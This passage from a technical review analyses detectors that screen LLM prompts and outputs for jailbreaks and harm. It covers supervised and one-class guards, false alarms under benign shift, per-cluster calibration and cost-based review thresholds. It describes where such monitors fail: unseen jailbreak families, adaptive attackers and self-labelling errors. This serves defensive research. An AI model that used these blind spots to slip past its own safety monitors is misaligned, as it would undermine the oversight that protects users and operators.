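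Supervised classifiers also generalise better to some new topics than to others. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) withheld four risk topics from the training data of a small guard model. The model did about as well on three of them as when it had trained on them, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, fell to 62.2%. The withheld and training prompts all came from WildGuardMix, so prompts on a new topic could still be written in a familiar style.

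Performance drops more when the test data come from a different dataset. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other datasets. The paper attributes this to superficial patterns in the training text. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained low-compute classifiers based on word and character frequencies on four sources of jailbreaks and tested them on five others. F1 fell to around 0.43 or lower. The classifiers also confidently labelled 72% of the unseen attacks as harmless, so a system that sends only uncertain cases to a stronger model would have let those attacks through.

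### Retraining as attacks change

A supervised classifier can be updated after release. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) arranged 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones by date, from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The team then used the detector to label each new week's prompts, added them to the training set as if the labels were correct, and retrained it. At a 0.1% FPR, this raised recall from 95.8% to 99.7%, the same as weekly retraining with human labels. It works because most new jailbreaks are close to older ones, so the current detector labels them correctly, and training on them helps it catch the next variation.

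The data probably makes this look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were made by repeatedly drawing from only 76 templates on a jailbreak-sharing website and inserting a different harmful request each time. Popular templates recur for months, so many later attacks use wording the detector has already processed. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that self-labelling also fails on a completely new technique. If the detector classifies the attack as harmless, it adds the prompt to the training data with the wrong label.

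One monitor proposed for such cases recognises jailbreaks by their effect. When a response looks harmful, the monitor separates the jailbreak from the request inside it and tries the jailbreak on ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it counts the prompt as a jailbreak. At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it found some new attacks that the detector missed. It needs no labelled jailbreaks, but it relies on a supervised classifier to judge the responses.

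Attackers who know how a detector works can adapt to it. The tests by Piet and colleagues and by Tehabsim and colleagues both exclude this possibility.

New labels for one family of harmful prompts can also make a detector worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues studied MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with stored harmless and harmful examples. On Llama-3, replacing 200 of its 800 harmful examples with SAA-style prompts raised recall on SAA from 0.2% to 100% at a 5% false positive rate, but average recall on the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall on SAA too, and average recall on the others fell from 47% to 10%.

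*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that the security company Sangfor uses to update its guard model and check for such losses. Once staff confirm a new threat and supply about 30 examples, LLMs write some 4,000 harmful and harmless texts related to the threat. The system then retrains the guard from its base model on these texts and the data kept from earlier rounds. It releases the new version only if F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has not fallen by more than 5 points on any earlier one.

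The company reports that a round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, and that the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. On requests for help with gambling, recall rose from 43% to 99% and the false positive rate fell from 18% to 1.5%. Starting recall was low partly because the team chose threats that the guard had already missed.

Retraining can start only after somebody notices the new harm, and one-class methods could help with that. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) adds novelty rejection to a supervised guard to decide when the guard should learn. It measures a prompt's Mahalanobis distance from the average safe example and from the average unsafe one, and treats the prompt as new if it is far from both. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a detector that monitors the stream of attacks instead of judging each prompt, and signals when the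 stream has changed enough to justify new examples or a new threshold.

When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on six new threats, its trigger fired on 20% to 60% of the texts for four of them. It never fired for the other two, misinformation about territorial sovereignty and about physical dangers, because the texts looked like ordinary traffic. Sangfor's own system looks for differences in meaning by averaging a text's distance from its ten nearest training examples, using one of the encoders in T3. It sends clusters of at least 30 unusual texts to staff, who decide whether they are harmful. Even so, Ming and colleagues report that new categories of harm are discovered mainly through customers, such as a bank that noticed the gambling requests in its own traffic.

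## False alarms on harmless but unusual text, and what a few labels repair

A one-class detector flags text that is unlike its safe reference set. This lets it flag new kinds of harm, but it also leads it to flag harmless text when traffic changes. Such a change, called benign shift, can happen when customers start writing in another language or a company adds a product that its chatbot has never discussed. Tehabsim and colleagues formalise a procedure that sets the threshold on harmless text, but it keeps false alarms within the budget only while harmless traffic still resembles that text.

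Suppose a share q of harmless traffic comes from a new source, and the detector flags a share β of it. If the detector still flags a share α of the rest, its overall false positive rate is

(1 − q)·α + q·β

If a detector flags 1% of familiar harmless text (α) and 98% of harmless text from a new source (β), the new source roughly doubles the number of false alarms when it supplies 1% of harmless traffic. The number rises almost sixfold when it supplies 5%.

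### Harmless conversations in Swahili

A β of 98% is realistic. MOOD includes 500 harmless conversations in Swahili, such as a knock-knock joke about a banana and an orange. Feng and colleagues produced them by machine-translating safe conversations from the familiar test set, so only the language is new.

The table shows how many of these conversations the Gemma 2 9B guard flags, alone and with the one-class scores added. Each threshold allows false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations.

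| Detector | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% |
| Guard with perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
| Guard with both | 97.8% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis distance, after 20 Swahili conversations join the reference data | 7.6% |

Perplexity looks much better here than it did in the tests on unfamiliar harm. Mahalanobis distance flags nearly all harmless Swahili text, while perplexity causes about a ninth as many false alarms. Perplexity's average recall in MOOD was less than two percentage points lower, but an operator who compared the two on recall alone would still choose Mahalanobis distance.

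The guard raised no false alarms on the 500 harmless Swahili conversations. At this threshold it flags 1% of familiar safe conversations, so about five false alarms would have been normal. The guard may recognise harmless Swahili, or it may give low scores to all Swahili, including harmful conversations. MOOD has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

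Feng and colleagues do not explain why just 20 examples can change a detector fitted to tens of thousands of conversations, but the formula for the Mahalanobis distance suggests a reason. Suppose 40,000 safe conversations have a variance of 1 along some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 100 units from the mean along it. Each added conversation contributes its squared distance to the variance, so 20 of them add about 20 × 100²/40,000 = 5. The variance rises to 6 and the standard deviation to about 2.4. A Swahili conversation's distance from the mean therefore falls from 100 standard deviations to about 41, while the distances of ordinary English conversations hardly change.

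The repair leaves average recall on MOOD's unsafe conversations at 44.8%. However, the rescaling applies to every text that differs from the reference data in the same direction, so it also makes a harmful conversation in Swahili less conspicuous. The system then has to recognise the harm from something other than the language. After the repair, the detector still flags harmless Swahili more than seven times as often as familiar conversations.

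Somebody also has to notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations are harmless. Feng and colleagues see this as routine maintenance, in which developers add harmless anomalies to the reference data as they find them. This requires no unsafe examples, so the operator of a purely one-class detector can do it too. But adding 20 conversations in Swahili may not reduce false alarms on Welsh, or on a new topic in English.

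### T3 in 14 languages

*Trust The Typical* reports much better results in other languages. T3 was fitted only to English prompts but reportedly performs consistently across more than 14 languages. On RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark of toxic text, the one-class SVM version has an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 languages. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the Gaussian mixture version scores between 0.947 and 0.960 in nine languages.

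These results show how T3 ranks harmful text in other languages, but not how it scores harmless text in those languages, because all the safe texts come from the held-out part of T3's own English collection. Only the harmful texts come from the benchmarks. The German test, for example, compares toxic German with harmless English instructions. A detector that flagged everything not written in English would reach an AUROC of 1 in 13 of the 14 languages without recognising any harm.

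The scores do not show whether T3 relies on this shortcut. Toxic English text gets an AUROC of 0.980, about the same as the other languages, so T3 can separate the benchmark from its reference set even when both are in English. If a foreign language made text look much stranger, the other languages should score higher than English, although there is little room above 0.98. *Trust The Typical* credits T3's multilingual encoders for these results. If the encoders place a German prompt close to its English translation, T3 may handle harmless German much better than the Mahalanobis distance in MOOD handled harmless Swahili. Scoring translated safe prompts, as Feng and colleagues did, would show whether T3 relies on the shortcut.

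The supervised guards vary more in this test. DuoGuard's AUROC on RTP-LX ranges from 0.825 in Russian to 0.993 in French, and the paper concludes that such guards are unreliable across regions. The low scores are a weakness for an operator with Russian users. But a detector whose scores depend on what the text means can be expected to vary somewhat between languages, and one that only recognised foreign languages would have shown no such variation. DuoGuard also beats both standard versions of T3 in five of the 14 languages, including English.

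### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

A harmless prompt, like a question about how to kill a computer process, can also be unusual because it sounds dangerous. OR-Bench tests whether detectors wrongly flag such prompts. T3's two versions have a reported FPR@95 of 22% and 25%, compared with 44% for DuoGuard and 53% for PolyGuard. The smaller Llama Guard model does better than T3, at 15%. The older out-of-distribution methods in the comparison are all at 69% or higher, and *Trust The Typical* claims that T3 reduces over-refusal by 75% relative to such methods.

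That claim depends on what the paper's FPR@95 measures. If the OR-Bench figures also follow the reverse definition, T3 catches as many as 78% of the harmful prompts at a 5% false positive rate. That is a good result, but the 22% would not measure how often T3 flags harmless prompts. T3 only matches DuoGuard on AUROC, and it did much worse on XSTest, so the OR-Bench result may not hold for other borderline prompts.

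In another of the paper's experiments, an LLM wrote a safety analysis of each prompt, which was placed before the text to help T3 with borderline cases. T3's FPR@95 rose from 22% to 33% with the Gaussian mixture and from 25% to 41% with the one-class SVM. According to the paper, the explicit safety labels in the analysis may have made borderline prompts look more like harmful ones.

### Harmless images from a second source

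Benign shift also affects detectors that handle images. JailDAM detects jailbreaks of models that accept both images and text. It learns from harmless examples alone, using an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an input and rebuild it. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) shows that JailDAM's original test was easy. The harmless examples for fitting and testing all came from one benchmark, split 80 to 20, while the jailbreaks came from elsewhere. A plain Mahalanobis distance, fitted to only 414 harmless examples, reached an AUROC of 0.994 on that test.

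The critique then adds harmless examples from other fields, such as questions about medical images.

| Test of JailDAM | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harmless examples | 0.913 | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| With unfamiliar harmless examples added | 0.706 | 56.9% | 94.5% |

JailDAM still catches nearly all the jailbreaks in the second test, so its worse performance comes almost entirely from false alarms. It raises about three false alarms for every four correct ones, compared with about one for every 19 in the original test. Part of this change could come from a different mix of safe and unsafe examples, but the AUROC, which does not depend on the mix, also falls by about 0.2.

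A benchmark can miss this weakness if its harmless examples all resemble the safe reference set. This is why simple distances looked excellent in JailDAM's original test and T3 looked excellent against tweets. To estimate false alarms, an operator therefore needs harmless examples from sources that were not used to fit the detector.

### Outlier exposure and synthetic outliers

One response to benign shift is to give the detector examples of what it should flag. In 2018 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed outlier exposure, which adds known outliers to the training data in the hope that the detector will also recognise other kinds. In the framework of Steinwart and colleagues, these outliers are a deliberately chosen sample from the reference distribution μ.

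The critique of JailDAM applies this idea to a multimodal model's activations. A small network first projects them to 256 dimensions in a way that separates harmless from malicious training examples. One of its detectors, MCD, then fits a Gaussian to each training dataset and computes

s(x) = distance to the nearest harmless dataset − distance to the nearest malicious dataset

using Mahalanobis distances. Suppose a question about an X-ray is 40 units from the nearest harmless dataset and 70 from the nearest malicious one, while a jailbreak is 38 and 12 units away. A one-class detector ranks the X-ray question as slightly more suspicious. MCD gives it a score of −30 and the jailbreak a score of 26. A second detector, KCD, makes the same kind of comparison with the distance to the 50th-nearest neighbour in each class. As the critique points out, such differences approximate the logarithm of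 the likelihood ratio.

The next table compares several detectors on a test with equal numbers of harmless and malicious examples from many sources. The test includes a type of attack absent from the training data. MCD and KCD use activations from LLaVA, an open image-and-text model.

| Detector | Training examples | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | Harmless only | 0.789 | 71% | 27% |
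| Logistic regression on general-purpose embeddings | Both classes | 0.617 | 38% | 18% |
| JailDAM with a second autoencoder for malicious examples | Both classes | 0.915 | 93% | 24% |
| KCD | Both classes | 0.977 | 94% | 10% |
| MCD | Both classes | 0.986 | 97% | 15% |

Adding malicious examples to JailDAM's own design greatly raises recall but only slightly reduces false alarms. Labels do not guarantee a good detector. Logistic regression, an ordinary supervised classifier, does worse than the original JailDAM when its inputs come from a separate general-purpose model. On the activations of another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, KCD and MCD flag between 18% and 25% of harmless examples. The critique's thresholds balance false alarms against missed malicious examples, so a stricter threshold would reduce both false alarms and recall.

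Outlier exposure also has trouble with harm that differs too much from its examples. When the critique tested KCD and MCD on multi-turn attacks, with no such attacks in the training data, both failed to detect them. Adding 5 to 10 examples of the new attack to the training data sharply improved performance while maintaining precision on the original datasets. This is encouraging for an operator who has already found a few cases of a new attack, but it offers little help with attacks that nobody has found.

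If no suitable collection of outliers exists, engineers can write or generate one. *Trust The Typical* objects that synthetic outliers require an "OOD oracle", someone who can anticipate the threats. A generator can only produce the kinds of harm its designers think of, and a detector trained on its output may learn to recognize the generator's style instead of the harm.

The same objection is weaker for synthetic harmless text. An operator often knows which languages its customers speak or which product it will launch next month, so it can generate safe examples before the traffic arrives. This can take little work, since Feng and colleagues' Swahili conversations came from a machine translator. These examples broaden the reference set but include nothing harmful, so the detector remains one-class.

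### Calibrating each cluster separately

Chen and colleagues test a different repair, which leaves the one-class detector unchanged and adjusts its scores using a small labelled sample. Their test adds two kinds of harmless text that were absent from the safe reference set: HellaSwag, a benchmark about how everyday scenes continue (10,042 examples), and the helpful part of HH-RLHF (43,835 examples).

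The table shows results for FREQMASK-KM before and after calibration with 1% of the unsafe texts and 1% of the new harmless ones. The AUROC measures how well the detector separates unsafe texts from all harmless texts, both familiar and new. The last three columns show the share of new harmless texts flagged when the threshold is set to flag 5% of familiar harmless ones.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC of supervised probe | New harmless text flagged before | Flagged after | Flagged by probe |
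|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 0.977 | 92% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 0.981 | 73% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 0.967 | 16% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 0.975 | 83% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.969 | 0.975 | 12% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 0.953 | 62% | 2.6% | 3.5% |

Before calibration, the detector's AUROC is below 0.5 on three models, which means it ranks harmless text as more suspicious than unsafe text more often than not. Chen and colleagues warn that an operator who faces many false alarms may raise the threshold and so miss more real harm. They do not recommend one-class detectors as a standalone replacement for supervised ones.

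#### How the adjustment works

FREQMASK-KM applies one threshold to all clusters, although the scale of distances from the centre varies greatly between clusters. Chen and colleagues looked at the 98 clusters on LLaMA3-8B that contain at least ten safe texts. The threshold that flags 5% of safe texts overall flags no safe texts in 71 of these clusters and more than half of them in seven others.

Half of the new harmless texts also fall in one to three clusters, and on every model these are different from the clusters that hold half of the unsafe texts. This makes it possible to lower the scores where new harmless texts are concentrated without lowering them where unsafe texts are concentrated.

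Calibration replaces the score s(x) of a text in cluster c with

g(x) = a_c·s(x) + b_c

and converts g(x) into a probability that the text is unsafe, 1/(1 + exp(−g(x))). Each cluster has its own a_c and b_c. A single pair for all clusters would leave the ranking unchanged, provided a is positive.

Suppose a harmless recipe falls in cluster 1 with a distance of 80, and an unsafe text falls in cluster 2 with a distance of 50. The original detector ranks the recipe as more suspicious. If calibration sets a = 0.05 and b = −7 for cluster 1, the recipe scores 0.05 × 80 − 7 = −3, or about a 5% probability of being unsafe. If it sets a = 0.1 and b = −3 for cluster 2, the unsafe text scores 0.1 × 50 − 3 = 2, or about 88%.

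Some clusters have too few labelled texts for a reliable fit. Chen and colleagues therefore first fit one pair, a₀ and b₀, to all the labelled texts together. They then choose each cluster's values to minimise

Σ wᵢ·loss(yᵢ, a_c·sᵢ + b_c) + λ[(a_c − a₀)² + (b_c − b₀)²]

The sum runs over the cluster's labelled texts, and the loss is the same cross-entropy used to train a linear probe. The second term keeps a_c and b_c close to the shared values unless the cluster's labels provide enough evidence for different ones. A cluster with no labelled texts keeps the shared values exactly.

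The weight wᵢ makes each labelled text count for all the texts it represents. At a sampling rate of 1%, a labelled unsafe text gets a weight of 100. A familiar safe text gets a weight of 2, because the calibration sample contains half of the familiar safe texts. The coefficient a_c can be negative, which reverses the order in clusters where unsafe texts lie closer to the centre than safe ones.

#### How few labels are enough

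The test has about 314,000 unsafe texts per model, so a one percent calibration sample contains about 3,100 of them, along with 540 of the new harmless texts. An operator with that many labels could train a supervised classifier instead.

Much smaller samples help too. With around ten labelled unsafe texts, the AUROC of FREQMASK-KM rises to between 0.73 and 0.89, depending on the model. This is far better than the uncalibrated detector but well below the probe's 0.95 to 0.98. Doubling the sample from 1% to 2% adds almost nothing.

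The supervised probe flags at most 7% of the new safe text, close to the 5% it flags of familiar safe text. After calibration, FREQMASK-KM has a higher AUROC than the probe on four of the six models, but at the 5% threshold each has higher recall on three. FREQMASK-KM detects between 68% and 98% of unsafe text, and the probe between 80% and 95%. After the same calibration, LEARNEDMASK-LORA has a higher AUROC than the probe on all six models and higher recall on five. If the probe's training data left out the two new domains, the calibrated detectors had an advantage, because they used labelled examples from both.

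It is also unclear how poorly the detector performed before calibration. With false alarms on 5% of familiar safe text, uncalibrated FREQMASK-KM caught between 0% and 30% of unsafe text in this test, but between 26% and 68% in Chen and colleagues' main comparison. The main comparison gives three kinds of harm equal weight, while this test pools all unsafe texts, so the largest source counts most. But this difference in weighting could explain the drop from 43% to 0% on Qwen3-8B only if the harms the detector catches made up a tiny part of the pool.

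#### Why the calibrated detector is no longer one-class

FREQMASK-KM learns its clusters and mask from safe text alone, but calibration uses unsafe labels to decide how to treat each cluster. One cluster on LLaMA3-8B contains 60,372 unsafe texts and only 510 safe ones. Calibration can give that cluster a high b_c, which flags almost every text in it, however far the text is from the centre. The calibrated detector is therefore a small supervised classifier with two inputs, the text's cluster and its distance from the centre.

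Like any supervised classifier, calibration depends on labelled harm that resembles future harm. If all the labelled texts in a cluster are safe, calibration lowers the probabilities there, which makes a new kind of harm in that cluster harder to catch than it would be under the shared values a₀ and b₀. The same risk exists in clusters where new harmless texts collect, because calibration lowers the score of every text in them.

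Chen and colleagues' test shows that a few thousand labels can correct a shift the operator has already noticed. It does not measure how much ability to detect new harm is lost, because the calibration and test texts come from the same three sources of harmful text and the same two new harmless domains. Leaving one kind of harm out of the calibration sample would measure that loss. Calibrating with HellaSwag and testing on HH-RLHF would show whether the correction carries over to harmless text from another source.

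## What abstention costs and how to compare detectors that abstain

Once a detector gives a probability that a text is unsafe, as Chen and colleagues' calibrated detector does, an operator can work out when a review is worth its cost. C. K. Chow published the standard rule for this in 1970.

### Chow's rule for three actions

An operator can release a text, block it or send it to review. Let p be the probability that the text is unsafe, c_m the cost of a miss, c_f the cost of wrongly blocking a safe text, and c_r the cost of a review. If reviewers are always right, the expected costs are:

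| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release | p·c_m |
| Block | (1 − p)·c_f |
| Review | c_r |

Review is cheaper than release when p > c_r/c_m, and cheaper than blocking when p < 1 − c_r/c_f. The operator should therefore review when

c_r/c_m < p < 1 − c_r/c_f

Suppose a review costs 1, a wrong block 10 and a miss 1,000. If p is the probability that a text is unsafe, the operator should release texts with p below 0.1%, block those above 90%, and review the rest. Without reviewers, the operator should block everything above about 1%, where the expected cost of releasing a text, 1,000p, exceeds the expected cost of blocking it, 10(1 − p). No text should be reviewed if a review costs more than c_m·c_f/(c_m + c_f), where c_m is the cost of a miss and c_f that of a wrong block. Here that limit is 9.9.

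Machine-learning papers usually assign a cost of 1 to both kinds of error and a cost of c to a review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyses this version, in which the operator reviews a text when p lies between c and 1 − c. Balsubramani (2016), in *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction*, interprets c as the highest probability of error the operator will tolerate. This symmetric rule is a poor fit for safety work. With c = 0.2, it releases a text that has a 19% chance of being unsafe, which has an expected cost of 190 under the costs given above.

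The invented e-mail drafts from the theory section illustrate the three-action rule. The table assumes that 0.1% of all drafts are unsafe.

| Kind of draft | Likelihood ratio | p | Cost of release | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | 0 | 0% | 0 | 10.0 | 1 | Release |
| Legal letters | 2 | 0.20% | 2.0 | 10.0 | 1 | Review |
| Drafts in Welsh | 3 | 0.30% | 3.0 | 10.0 | 1 | Review |
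| Account notices | 12 | 1.19% | 11.9 | 9.9 | 1 | Review |
| Everything else | 0.33 | 0.03% | 0.3 | 10.0 | 1 | Release |

Without reviewers, the operator would block every account notice and release the rest. Per million drafts, this would produce 49,950 wrong blocks and 400 misses, at a total cost of 899,500. With reviewers, 90,610 drafts go to review and 300 unsafe drafts get through, at a total cost of 390,610. No draft is suspicious enough to block automatically. At this base rate, p reaches 90% only when a kind of text is about 9,000 times as common among unsafe drafts as among safe ones.

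Reviewers also make mistakes, and these affect the upper threshold far more than the lower one. If reviewers miss one unsafe text in ten but never block a safe one, a review costs 1 + 100p on average. The lower threshold rises from 0.10% to 0.11%, while the upper one falls from 90% to about 8%, because each unsafe text a reviewer releases still costs 1,000. Above 8%, blocking the text has a lower expected cost than sending it to review.

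### Where the probability comes from

Chow's rule needs a calibrated p, meaning that one in five texts with p = 20% is unsafe. The decision depends only on which side of each threshold p falls. With thresholds at 20% and 80%, for example, the decision is the same whether p is 88% or 96%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice, but the rule doesn't require them.

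A threshold at 0.1% is harder to check. If the classifier's estimates are accurate, about ten of 10,000 texts with p close to 0.1% are unsafe, and an operator would have to label all 10,000 to confirm this.

A supervised classifier can supply p, but its estimate usually needs correction. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose LLMs and four guard models as moderators on about 1,400 texts from seven safety benchmarks. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Temperature scaling, a standard remedy, divides the log-odds by a single number T fitted on labelled texts. It cut calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

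The classifier's probabilities also reflect the share of unsafe texts in its calibration data, which was about half in Hu's benchmark. If safe and unsafe texts each look the same in live traffic as in that data, the operator can correct the probabilities by multiplying the odds by π/(1 − π), where π is the share of unsafe texts in live traffic.

The two corrections can change the decision. Llama-3.1-8B, the most overconfident model, needed a temperature of T = 9.0. If it rates a text 99% likely to be unsafe, temperature scaling lowers that to about 62%, and then adjusting for a base rate of 0.1% lowers it to 0.17%. Chow's rule would block the text at 99%, but at 0.17% the text only just qualifies for review.

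A one-class score does not provide p. By Bayes' rule,

p = π·p₁(x) / (π·p₁(x) + (1 − π)·p₀(x))

and a one-class detector estimates at most p₀, the density of safe text. The operator has to assume a base rate π and a density p₁ for unsafe text. Suppose the operator of the e-mail system assumes that each of the five kinds of draft contains 20% of the unsafe ones. The estimated p is then 2.0% for verse, 1.0% for legal letters and for Welsh, 0.4% for account notices and 0.02% for everything else.

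These estimates are badly wrong because they rank verse, which is perfectly safe, as the most dangerous kind of draft. The resulting decisions are still nearly right, because reviews take so little effort that almost anything suspicious is worth reviewing. The operator's only mistake is to review verse unnecessarily.

The errors matter much more when reviewers have time for only 5% of drafts. Ranking drafts by rarity then finds 10% of the unsafe ones, while ranking them by their true probability of being unsafe finds 60%, as in the section on theory.

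### Abstaining without any labels

An operator who doesn't want to assume p₁ can base abstention on something other than the probability of harm. Perini and Davis (2023), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection*, propose REJEX, which uses no labels. They rule out novelty rejection because anomalies are usually novel, so the detector would abstain on most of the cases it is meant to catch. REJEX instead abstains on cases near the detector's threshold, where a slightly different training set could have changed the verdict.

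REJEX needs one assumption, the share γ of anomalies in the data. The detector's threshold is the score that a share γ of the n training examples reach or exceed. For a new example, let ψ be the share of training scores that are no higher than its own. The probability that the detector would flag the example after training on a fresh sample is approximately

P(flag) = P(Binomial(n, q) > n(1 − γ)), with q = (1 + nψ)/(2 + n)

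REJEX abstains unless this probability is extremely close to 0 or 1. In the experiments, the margin was e⁻³², or about 10⁻¹⁴.

With a safe reference set, an operator could use the accepted false positive rate in place of γ. For 10,000 safe texts and a rate of 5%, the formula sends texts to review if they score between about the 93.2nd and 96.5th percentiles of the reference set, which is 3.3% of safe traffic. With 206,000 texts, as many as Chen and colleagues had, the review rate drops to about 0.7%.

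The detector may be no better at recognising harm after this drop. Perini and Davis prove that the zone of abstention shrinks to nothing as n grows, because unlimited data would determine the threshold exactly. In the worked example with 100 dimensions, the distance test used the exact safe distribution and still missed 84% of unsafe text. REJEX would not abstain on any of that text, because it measures whether a verdict is stable, and a detector can be consistently wrong about a harmful answer that resembles safe ones.

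Perini and Davis tested REJEX with 12 detectors on 34 datasets from fields such as healthcare, finance and image processing. With both errors costing 1 and a review costing γ, REJEX reduced total cost by more than 19% compared with never abstaining. It abstained on 12.9% of cases on average. A version that used labels to choose the best cut-off abstained on 11.4%, and its average cost was 0.6% lower. But that version used the same detectors and stability measure, so the comparison only shows that labels add little to the choice of cut-off. A supervised classifier would also use labels to learn to recognize anomalies.

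### Risk-coverage curves

Operators often know how many reviewers they have but not what a miss costs. *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction* therefore treats a second version of the problem, in which the operator caps the review rate and minimizes the error rate under that cap. Balsubramani proves that in his setting both versions have the same set of best classifiers, so setting a cap is another way of choosing a cost. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) also covers the reverse problem, in which the operator fixes an acceptable error rate and automates as many decisions as possible.

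A risk-coverage curve shows all these options at once. Coverage is the share of texts that the detector decides without review, and selective risk is the error rate among those texts. To draw the curve, a researcher ranks labelled texts by the detector's confidence, gradually removes the least confident ones, and recalculates the error rate each time. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) plots the same trade-off against the reject rate. If the detector abstained at random, the error rate would stay the same on average as coverage fell.

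Hu's results show how much the benefit of review can differ between models with similar calibration.

| Model | Calibration error | Error rate without review | Error rate on the rest after review of the least confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% |

Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B have almost the same calibration error, but review cuts Qwen's error rate by two thirds and OLMo's by less than a quarter. OLMo makes many of its mistakes with high confidence, so reviewers never see them. Temperature scaling cannot help because it leaves the ranking by confidence unchanged.

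Selective risk has two weaknesses as a measure for safety work. It counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and it depends on the base rate. If 0.1% of traffic is unsafe, a detector that releases everything has an error rate of only 0.1% at full coverage, even though it misses every unsafe output.

Hu addresses both problems with a cost formula for detectors that do not abstain:

R = (1 − π)·FPR + π·λ·(miss rate)

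where λ is the cost of a miss relative to that of a false alarm. At the costs used above, λ is 100. With a base rate of 0.1%, R comes to 0.15 for OLMo, 0.19 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.28 for Gemma. OLMo is the cheapest of the three although it misses 54% of harmful texts, because it raises the fewest false alarms. But releasing everything costs only 0.10, so an operator who let any of these models block text automatically would lose money on it.

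For detectors that abstain, the same approach gives the cost per text as

c_r·(review rate) + c_f·(1 − π)·(share of safe texts blocked) + c_m·π·(share of unsafe texts released)

A researcher can compare any two detectors this way, given some labelled unsafe texts and a realistic base rate. An operator who can't quantify how bad each kind of error is can set separate limits on the shares of safe and unsafe texts that go to review, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* proposes. With a million texts a day and a base rate of 0.1%, a 5% limit on safe texts allows about 50,000 reviews a day, and reviewing every unsafe text would add only 1,000.

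### Conformal thresholds and their guarantees

Conformal methods choose thresholds that keep an error rate within a limit for any detector, even one with poor scores. They do this by ranking the detector's scores on texts held back from training. Suppose an operator has 999 such texts, all safe, and accepts false alarms on 5% of safe texts. The threshold is the 950th lowest score. If a new safe text comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top 50, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

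The same argument gives a threshold for releasing text. With 99 unsafe texts and an accepted miss rate of 5%, the operator releases only texts that score below the fifth-lowest unsafe score. Texts between the two thresholds go to review. A one-class detector's upper threshold can be set from safe text alone, but the lower one requires unsafe examples. At a base rate of 0.1%, an operator labelling random traffic would have to read about 99,000 texts to find 99 unsafe ones.

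These limits hold on average over possible calibration sets. With only 99 unsafe texts, the true miss rate in a given deployment typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points.

Some conformal guarantees also bound a model's estimate of harm rather than harm itself. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a system that rewrites a passage when a guard model rates it as unsafe, and derives an upper bound on the risk of the final output. If 500 calibration outputs have an average risk of 5%, the formula gives a bound of about 7% with 90% confidence. But the paper defines risk as one minus the guard's probability that the output is safe, so the bound excludes any harm the guard does not recognise.

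All of these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that new texts and calibration texts could swap places without changing the statistics. Benign shift breaks this assumption. In the worst case, the detector flags everything from a new source, and Mahalanobis distance came close to this on harmless Swahili. If such a source supplies 2% of harmless traffic, a false alarm rate meant to stay at 1% rises to almost 3%.

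New kinds of harm weaken the limit on misses in the same way. If a third of unsafe texts are of a new kind, the miss rate can reach 37% despite a 5% limit. This limit is also harder to keep up to date. An operator can recalculate the upper threshold every day from recent traffic, because nearly all of it is safe and the few unsafe texts hardly change the ranks. Recalculating the lower threshold requires finding fresh examples of harm.

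### A million outputs a day

Suppose a company's chatbot writes a million outputs a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are unsafe. The company sends every flagged output to a reviewer and sets the threshold to flag 5% of safe outputs. The next table uses the recall that Chen and colleagues measured on GPT-oss-20B for the linear probe and LEARNEDMASK-LORA, their one-class detector. The counts are calculated from these figures, not observed in a deployed system. As before, a review costs 1 and a miss costs 1,000.

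| | Linear probe | LEARNEDMASK-LORA |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at 5% FPR | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Safe outputs sent to review | 49,950 | 49,950 |
| Unsafe outputs sent to review | 948 | 719 |
| Total reviews | 50,898 | 50,669 |
| Share of reviewed outputs that are unsafe | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Unsafe outputs missed | 52 | 281 |
| Total cost | 102,898 | 331,669 |

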